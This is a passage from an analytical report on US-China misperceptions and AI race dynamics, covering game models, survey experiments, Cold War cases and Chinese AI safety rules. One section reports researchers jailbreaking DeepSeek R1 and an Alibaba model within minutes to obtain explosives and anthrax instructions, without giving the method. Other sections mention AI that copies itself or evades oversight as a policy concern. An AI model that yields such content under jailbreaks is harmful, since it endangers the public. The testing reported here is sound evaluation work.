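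They also suggest extending the model so that states can disagree about how decisive the race is. A state might then cut corners on safety only because it thought its rival saw the race as winner-takes-all. Eric Schmidt's reading of China's 2017 AI plan as a plan to dominate the industry could have this effect even if US policymakers had no beliefs about China's social credit system.

Beliefs about a rival's governance can also change how bad losing seems. Someone who expects a victorious China to export citizen scores might put the payoff for showing restraint while the rival races at −4 instead of 0. If the other payoffs in the worked example stay the same and breaches can't be caught, restraint is then worthwhile only if *p* is at least 86 percent. An accurate account of social credit would remove part of this fear, but not the part that comes from police use of cameras and data in Xinjiang.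 Hostility also matters in the race models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, the weaker one doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Whether the AI race is an assurance game

The worked example depends heavily on the assumption that a government would rather show restraint alongside its rival than race ahead alone. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round no belief about the rival's intentions would change the government's best choice. An agreement could work only if it made cheating worse for a government than complying.

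*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hit everyone, including the winner. The risk of a damaging mistake is normally a reason to wait, but if the first to succeed gains a large advantage, the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. In this model, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. If a government expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, holding back gives up the prize and may not prevent the disaster.

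Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The disagreement is partly about payoffs, such as how much the winner gains and how likely a disaster is. Nobody has measured these, and officials in the same government may disagree about them. The models generally treat each state as one player with one set of beliefs, which doesn't fit Washington or the many agencies that run social credit in China.

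## Experiments and historical cases of misjudged rivals

Formal models assume that a government forms a belief about its rival and then acts on that belief. Researchers can't experiment on governments, but they can ask people in two rival countries how to respond to the same move, changing one detail of the scenario at a time to see its effect.

### Imagining the rival's point of view

A popular remedy for misperception is perspective-taking, which means imagining how your own actions look to a rival before judging it. The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics.

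*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes experiments from 2016 in which American and Chinese respondents considered conflict scenarios set in the South China Sea and Hawaii. The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw things. Both publics believed that their own country acted defensively and the other offensively, the pattern that drives a security dilemma. It was stronger in China, where people saw American intentions far more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones.

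Perspective-taking made Americans more willing to answer a Chinese de-escalation with one of their own, but it backfired among Chinese respondents, who became more inclined to escalate after an American de-escalation. Abbe says they took the American move as a sign of weakness, but also that the exercise made them quicker to see American actions as signs of resolve than as signs of trust. These two explanations don't fit together very well.

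Imagining a rival's point of view gives people no new facts about the rival, so they rely on what they already believe. Someone who thinks Washington wants to hold China down will imagine that motive in more detail.

Perspective-taking seems to work better when the subject is a treaty rather than a standoff. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports three waves of an experiment with 6,292 respondents on agreements with China or India about climate change or nuclear nonproliferation. Prompting people to see the issue as other states do modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among people weakly attached to a political party. An AI safety agreement resembles these treaties in some ways, but it would also involve a technology that both militaries want.

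Reminding people of reasons to feel safe doesn't seem to help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, prompting people to consider four things that theorists expect to calm a security dilemma, including economic ties and the fact that the other side feels threatened too. The prompts did not easily reduce people's sense of threat.

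How different the rival seems may matter more. In one experiment that Abbe describes, American adults preferred military de-escalation in the South China Sea but generally assumed that Chinese citizens wanted to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate. In another, American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were. American adults guessed Chinese values more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

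These findings support Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' argument that people exaggerate the gap between Eastern and Western values. The citizen-score story makes China look unlike any other country, so it could plausibly push people towards the stereotype, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

### What polls measure

In 2012 the Carnegie Endowment (an American think tank) and the China Strategic Culture Promotion Association polled the public and elites in the United States and China. Mic's *This Study Shows What the Chinese Really Think Of America* reports that 15 percent of 1,004 ordinary Americans and 12 percent of 2,597 ordinary Chinese saw the other country as an enemy. Among the elites, 2 percent of 305 Americans held this view, compared with a much higher share of the Chinese.

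The Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015), a collection of four reports edited by Johnston and Shen, analyzes this poll more closely. According to Jiao, the first report found that Chinese respondents generally attributed negative traits to Americans and viewed their compatriots more positively, although this didn't necessarily lead them to denigrate Americans. Johnston and Shen warned that efforts to change Chinese beliefs about the United States might achieve little because government-controlled education and propaganda shape those beliefs so powerfully.

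Despite the book's title, much of this evidence shows dislike rather than misperception, because a claim like "Americans have bad traits" is hard to check. Polls are more useful here when respondents answer questions with known answers, or when each side guesses what the other thinks.

Dislike also changes too quickly to depend mainly on knowledge of the other country's institutions. In the Pew Research Center surveys that Abbe cites, the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and the share with a favourable view rose from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2026. Millions of Americans probably did not learn how China is governed in those three years. Abbe suspects that Americans may now respond to perspective-taking more as the Chinese did in 2016.

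### Correcting a false belief

There doesn't seem to be an experiment in which people learn the truth about social credit, or about China's AI safety rules, and are then asked whether they support an AI agreement. The nearest recent test is about foreign investment. In *When Facts Fail*, Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked 2,365 Germans what share of foreign direct investment in their country came from China. The average guess was about 33 percent, and the true figure is about 1 percent.

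The researchers then randomly divided the households into four groups. One saw the true figures beside their own guesses, with a chart that put China in 13th place. Two others read expert opinions for or against Chinese investment, and a control group received no information. Seeing the true figures improved people's views of how Chinese investment affects jobs and innovation by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. But it didn't change which investors they preferred. In a series of choices between hypothetical proposals, people were 40 percentage points less likely to pick a Chinese investor than an otherwise identical one from the EU. When the proposal was to buy a bankrupt company, a Chinese buyer had to save about 350 jobs to be rated as highly as a Western buyer that saved 250. Neither gap was smaller in the groups that saw the figures or read expert opinions.

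The likely reason is that most of the opposition didn't rest on the error that was corrected. Before the experiment, 64 percent thought Chinese investment was bad for Germany's political autonomy, and someone who distrusts Beijing can object to 1 percent as easily as to 33. Correcting Americans' beliefs about social credit could have just as little effect if they mainly object to China's policies on Xinjiang or Taiwan. However, Kaeppel and colleagues cite a 2019 Canadian study in which correcting beliefs about Chinese investment did improve attitudes.

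People can also warm to a foreign population without having their misperceptions corrected. Li and Shi, in *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, found that Americans and Chinese viewed each other more favourably when they thought of the other country as people rather than as an abstract state. However, an AI agreement would be with the state.

One laboratory study supports the view that conflicting interests matter more than bad information. "Rationalist Experiments on War" (Quek, 2015), as summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, compared two explanations for conflict. One is private information, where one side knows something the other doesn't. The other is the commitment problem, where a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information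 made no significant difference while power was shifting between the players. If AI shifts power quickly, a government might refuse an agreement even with a perfectly accurate picture of its rival, because it fears what the rival will be able to do in five years.

### Messages about an AI race

An older experiment, reported in GovAI's 2019 *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about AI directly. All the American respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead. Two others carried warnings that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

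Most of the treatments had little effect. The exception was the Musk article, which reduced support for more military investment in AI by 27 percent. Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect, so either Musk was unusually persuasive or the result was partly due to chance. The experiment also can't show how talk of a race affects people, because even the control group had read about one. Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperating with China and expanding military AI, and 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI.

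The same survey gives a little evidence on whether Americans' image of Chinese surveillance affects their expectations for cooperation on AI safety. On average, respondents thought cooperation was slightly less likely on preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties (40 percent) than on making AI systems follow human values (48 percent).

More recent polls show that many Americans misjudge China's progress in AI. Seth and Quaggin report that 36 percent of Americans in a 2026 Pew survey believed China was more advanced in developing AI. This is wrong for the most capable models, where American companies still lead, though it may be right for factory robots. In the same survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the AI leader (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a survey described in RAND's *Majority of Americans See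 U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the hope that people who know more about the technology will be less competitive.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll, when forced to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities published by the Jamestown Foundation, 85 percent said their government should regulate AI, close to the 82 percent of American adults who supported regulation in a 2022 poll.

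People can want AI rules at home without wanting an international agreement. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in Germany, India, Britain and two other countries preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese and American publics, whose governments matter most, were therefore among the least enthusiastic about international regulation, and the finding does not suggest that they had misunderstood each other.

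### From the public to officials

Ordinary people don't negotiate AI agreements, so it matters how well the results of experiments on the public apply to the people who do. In a 2022 paper, Kertzer analysed 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the elites' basic backgrounds rather than their knowledge of foreign policy.

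Officials usually decide in groups, which don't seem to correct individuals' misjudgments. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. In another experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information. A committee that starts with a mistaken view of China may therefore hold it more firmly than a survey respondent would.

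A few people's beliefs can also have a large effect on policy, which an average across the public would not show. Kertzer and colleagues studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a conflictual policy, even after accounting for his own views.

Officials also have careers to protect. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals about China. They found more diversity of opinion than Washington's reputation suggests, but many participants complained of groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed mentioned professional pressure. Someone under that pressure may repeat the citizen-score story without believing it, in which case they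 have no false belief to correct.

Some officials fear rivals for reasons that have little to do with those rivals. *The Damocles Delusion*, which draws on experiments, data on elites and Cold War documents, finds that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. In the American documents, a sense of American power was associated with greater fear of the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

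American elites also misread their own voters. Kertzer and colleagues compared 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with 13,687 ordinary Americans in surveys between 2004 and 2024, and found that elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If elites make the same mistake about AI, they might reject an agreement that voters would accept. Comparable research on Chinese officials seems to be scarce, which is a serious gap because cooperation depends equally on what Beijing believes.

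### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s, which Emery-Xu and colleagues used to illustrate their model, also shows how a government handled a false belief about a rival's strength. In August 1958, ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. The Air Force's forecasts were among the highest, and it stood to receive many of the missiles that the United States would build in response. President Eisenhower had doubts, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of mass deployment. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he didn't want to discuss secret flights in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

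The real missile gap favoured the United States, because the first Soviet intercontinental missile was so cumbersome that Moscow was waiting for a better one. Khrushchev hid the delay by boasting. Spy satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, did most to correct the American overestimate. By September 1961 the American estimate of existing Soviet launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was stronger.

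The correction did not end the build-up. Kennedy had already sped up missile programmes in his first months in office, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted them, and many planners thought superiority was worth having for its own sake. The false belief probably made the build-up faster and easier to win support for, but the build-up could continue without it.

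Gilpatric's speech publicly revealed that Khrushchev had been bluffing, and some historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. If they are right, correcting a misperception helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, and governments have reason to consider how to correct a mistake in public as well as whether to do so.

### Soviet disbelief about American biological weapons

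President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections. It then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian organisation, did much of the new work. Together with the military's laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

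Many of them believed that the Americans were doing the same. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in his memoir that he had thought Nixon's announcement was a lie. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found buildings that were empty or had other uses. He concluded that the programme had ended. By his account, military officials still wanted the delegation to report that it was running. He soon resigned and moved to the United States in 1992.

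The disbelief was wrong but had some basis. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that the FBI fed Soviet military intelligence false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme, which would mean the US government helped create the misperception.

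The disbelief looks more like an excuse for the Soviet programme than its cause, though. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, well before the United States had a programme. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to use modern genetics to make weapons, which could also bring money to a science that Soviet politics had crippled for decades. The military was interested, and without inspections there was little risk of getting caught. If Soviet leaders had sincerely feared a hidden American programme, they would have had good reason to demand inspections. But they had opposed inspections, which would have exposed their own laboratories once they were cheating.

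The disbelief probably did matter among the scientists lower down. The programme needed thousands of them to be willing, and it was easier to make plague weapons if they thought the Americans were making them too. What happened after the 1991 visit fits this reading, since Alibek changed his mind after seeing the American sites but his superiors still wanted to hear the same things. It is harder to establish what the Politburo itself believed in the early 1970s, and its members could have been sincerely afraid while also having other motives.

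Outsiders meanwhile made the opposite error. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. They had some reason to be wary of American accusations, because in 1981 the US government had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson and others found that samples of the substance were bee droppings.

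Even governments that suspected a violation greatly underestimated its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later, Meselson's own team published evidence that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

Moscow wrongly thought that its rival was cheating, while many in the West wrongly thought that Moscow mostly wasn't. Better mutual understanding would have changed both beliefs and made the West trust Moscow less. Exposure of Moscow's cheating did not fully settle the matter. Britain, the United States and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

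### Seismographs in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s, American officials had two main doubts about a ban on nuclear tests. They thought small Soviet explosions would be very hard to detect without instruments inside the country, which Moscow seemed unlikely to allow. They also said the Soviet Union had probably broken an existing limit of 150 kilotons per test.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the two countries' main nuclear test sites. That July, American seismologists set up their first station near Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site. The first belief was wrong, or had at least become wrong under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had suspended Soviet tests and wanted the United States to do the same.

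The second belief rested largely on a misjudgment of the rock under the Kazakh test site. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its shock waves, and American estimates had relied on experience in Nevada. The Kazakh rock carries the waves more efficiently, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same size. Some scientists had pointed this out for years, and the new stations measured it directly. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

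The openness had limits. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The Reagan administration was unenthusiastic about the project, and Soviet scientists had trouble getting permission to visit the matching sites in the United States. But in 1988 the two governments ran an official version, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. This helped them agree in 1990 on new checks for the 150-kiloton limit, and the treaty that set the limit came into force that year, 16 years after they had signed it.

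A complete ban took longer, for reasons that had little to do with seismology. The Reagan administration said that the United States needed to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. It kept that position while the evidence on detection improved, and American tests continued until 1992. The scientists had removed one objection to a ban, but not the one that mattered most to its opponents. Something similar happened in Germany when Kaeppel and colleagues corrected beliefs about Chinese investment.

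### Small stakes and large ones

A survey experiment can isolate a cause because researchers randomly choose who gets the information. Historians can't rerun 1961 without the satellites to see how many missiles Kennedy would have built, so anyone who thinks the missile gap drove the arms race has to argue against other explanations that fit the same events.

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong about China, and no ministry's budget depends on their answers. In the historical cases, the people who held the false belief often benefited from it, as when the Air Force got missiles and Soviet biologists got laboratories. An experiment that removes such interests to measure the effect of information will probably overstate that effect inside a government.

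A survey experiment could also understate how much correcting a misperception changes beliefs, because a paragraph in a survey, like a rival's own assurance, is much less persuasive than evidence the rival would have found hard to fake. Such evidence changed beliefs in all three cases. Kaeppel and colleagues gave people one chart, American analysts had months of photographs from their own satellites, and Alibek walked through the rival's buildings himself.

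The historical cases are also a biased sample. People remember the missile gap because the error was large and the truth came out. Misreadings that did no harm, or that nobody checked, leave historians much less to study. Three famous examples therefore can't show how often a false belief about a rival changes what a government does.

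## How the United States and China read each other's AI rules

China publishes most of its AI rules, so American analysts who want to know whether it regulates AI mainly need someone who reads Chinese. Mistakes persist anyway, and American policy may depend on those mistakes. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many clever people have defended American strategy to him right after saying they weren't China experts.

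There is little evidence that anyone infers China's AI policy from its social credit system, which is one step in the argument that false beliefs about that system lead to failed agreements. A 2025 article in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the 2020 paper on misunderstandings, and the researcher Kristy Loke describes American errors about Chinese AI, and social credit isn't among them. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) doesn't mention it either, although Sheehan thinks that foreigners often "wildly" misunderstand how each country regulates AI. The nearest link is surveillance, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan raised concerns about Chinese influence on facial recognition standards. Interviews with officials or a search of congressional speeches might still turn up people who reason from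 citizen scores to AI.

Someone who reasoned from an accurate picture of China's social credit system would understand its AI rules fairly well. In both fields, China has no national law, several agencies issue rules for particular problems, and some of the most important texts are guidelines. The NDRC, the planning agency that helps run social credit, also works on AI.

### What China's rules require

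China regulates AI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that American policymakers hear it has little intention of doing so. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, considers China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies must register their models with the authorities and test them using technical standards that experts from industry, universities and government write together.

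The Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet, runs the registration. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, says standards that took effect in November 2025 require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month and guard against 31 kinds of risk.

Chinese regulators usually write rules for one application at a time, which The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. In 2026 they introduced or implemented rules on companion chatbots, deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents in May.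 In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao writes that by July regulators were moving from broad principles towards detailed, risk-based requirements.

China still has no general AI law. The State Council began work on one in 2023, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China would speed up comprehensive AI legislation.

China's AI rules address loss of control mainly in guidance. On 14 September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third edition of its framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and it calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. One of the framework's five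 principles is about preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of agents. But the committee also calls promoting innovation the top priority.

Companies don't have to follow the framework. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising them, which gives companies a reason to take it seriously. Even so, an American official could not learn from the framework whether China legally requires its most advanced developers to test for loss of control.

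### Whether China worries about catastrophic risk

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from officials and leading experts in both countries. They searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and Durgin translated the statements that had no English version. In both countries they found prominent people who worried that AI might escape human control or set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly make themselves more capable. For example, computer scientists at Peking University had written that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default.

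Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that some influential Chinese people held these views by 2024, but not how common the views were.

Ding and seven co-authors worked more systematically, reading 44 documents in the original languages (30 Chinese and 14 American) and marking 430 passages on risks or ways of governing AI. They adapted their categories from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policies, but collected the documents elsewhere. Two team members independently graded how closely the countries agreed on each subject, and the team settled differences between the grades by discussion.

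| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and others together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
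| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong agreement is mostly on uncontroversial matters. On dangerous capabilities, the overlap was only moderate, and the details are less encouraging than that rating. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Ding and his co-authors found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades human oversight, but much more discussion of it in the American ones.

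The American half of the comparison is now dated. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The selection of Chinese documents may lean towards safety, because some came from a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety. Its staff argued in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* that China was much more active in this area than many Western commentators thought.

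More recent statements come from more senior officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, lists several in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At Davos in January 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The memo contains only encouraging quotations, and most come from speeches to foreigners or at international meetings, where a government that just wanted to look responsible would say much the same.

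In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and which threatens human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Because the warning appeared in the Party's own journal, it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article did not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy.

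### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

China has also set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

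Researchers found that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. The British and American institutes test advanced models themselves, but CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on such work domestically. Some of its members do run tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

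Several people behind CnAISDA seem sincerely worried about AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, another leading figure, advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mainly because it wants a place in global discussions, but they could not establish exactly how the association is related to the government.

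CnAISDA may already be losing its role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new China-led world organisation would replace it as Beijing's main vehicle for AI safety. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that this organisation started work in July 2026 with 29 founding members, but without the United States, Britain or the EU.

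Some of China's most influential scientists care about catastrophic risk, and the belief that China doesn't care no longer fits what its official bodies publish. This evidence doesn't show how much economic growth or military advantage Chinese leaders would give up to reduce the risk.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing accidents, misuse or loss of control, while "security" suggests protection against hackers, spies or enemies of the state. A Chinese official can use *anquan* for all of these, so an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

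Translators of the same Chinese text have chosen differently between "safety" and "security". Ding and his co-authors use "safety" for the subject of a 2024 standard from TC260, while Wasil and Durgin use "security". In July 2024, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. Singer and colleagues translate this as a "safety" system, as do Ding and his co-authors, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write "AI security oversight system". Loke also worked on the paper with Ding.

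The choice can change what foreigners think Beijing has promised. MIRI quotes The Economist, which wrote that the July 2024 decision referred to AI's potential to endanger humans and saw it as a sign that Xi Jinping took warnings of disaster seriously. Singer and colleagues point out that the Party didn't say which risks it meant. The passage also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity, which partly supports The Economist's reading, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

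The opposite mistake is also possible. Ding and his co-authors found that tests by a state-linked Chinese think tank listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A foreigner who saw only that heading might take all the tests for censorship and miss one related to chemical weapons. However, testing whether a model will print forbidden information is narrower than testing whether it makes a weapon easier to build.

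A better translation of *anquan* can't fully solve this, because the Chinese authors may have had more than one meaning in mind. Negotiators could instead name the risks and tests they mean. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have worked on this problem in regular talks between non-officials, known as a Track 2 dialogue. Each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

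### The case that Western researchers are too hopeful

Colville, of the China Media Project, argues that Western researchers see more agreement with China on AI safety than there is. Colville's examples include Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that China cares about "the same safety risks as us".

Colville's first argument is about the meaning of *anquan* in binding standards. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which Singer took as evidence of a surprising consensus with Western developers. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the standards that took effect in November 2025. Those standards list violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. Sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treat the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville concludes that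 the companies probably understood their pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first.

He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work. The third recommended some but also promoted government initiatives.

The standards are good evidence of censorship, but only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. A company that has to censor its chatbot may also worry about losing control of it, and its engineers could have had both concerns in mind when they signed. Still, the standards show that a Western diplomat can't assume a Chinese promise of "AI safety" refers mainly to disasters.

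In a second article for the China Media Project, from late 2025, Colville argues that China's safety practice falls short of its rhetoric. Using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, he and his colleagues took about five minutes to get DeepSeek's R1 and a model from Alibaba to explain how to make explosives, drugs and anthrax. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that the most resistant models took its testers up to seven hours. DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that its model was up to three times as easy to trick as comparable ones, a problem the company said it had solved with an extra control system.

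Colville thinks national strategy explains much of this. China promotes open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and making models safer might make them less accessible. The State Council wants AI to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy and society within two years. Colville expects provincial governments to put such targets ahead of safety, as they often did with environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He also quotes an official commentary saying that an earlier TC260 framework would win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

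Sheehan's July 2026 article answers part of the criticism, though it is not a direct reply. He agrees that China's early regulations served mainly to control information. Regulators have since used the same tools for other purposes, such as governing companion chatbots and agents, and a system of registration and testing can accommodate new tests. He thinks expert talks can show whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it, but they can't guarantee that it will act, and he doesn't ask Washington to trust Beijing.

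The two sides are closer than Colville's articles suggest. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the Party's "unwavering focus" on controlling information as well as its growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Singer and colleagues said that CnAISDA had not yet led to rigorous safety tests in China.

Colville's evidence about practice is strong for late 2025, and the newer framework and the *Qiushi* article don't refute it because they are statements, not actions. But weak safeguards don't prove that the concern is insincere. DeepSeek may have lacked the skill or time to fix the problem, or cared more about releasing its model. A Chinese company's decision to delay a powerful model because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities would be more informative. Until then, officials may be equally wrong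 to assume that China already controls these risks well or that it ignores them.

### The race to general intelligence

A second Western belief is that China is following one central plan in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. A defence contractor and a think tank soon said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the contest mattered at least as much as the space race.

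Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI. They found that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. Government policy aimed mostly at getting companies to use AI, and they found no sign of a huge government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. In their view, the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of China to argue for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation.

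Chinese sources largely support them. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University who contributed to the Tsinghua report, writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC elites voice AI skepticism* quotes the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer as saying that large models were still far from being real production tools. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

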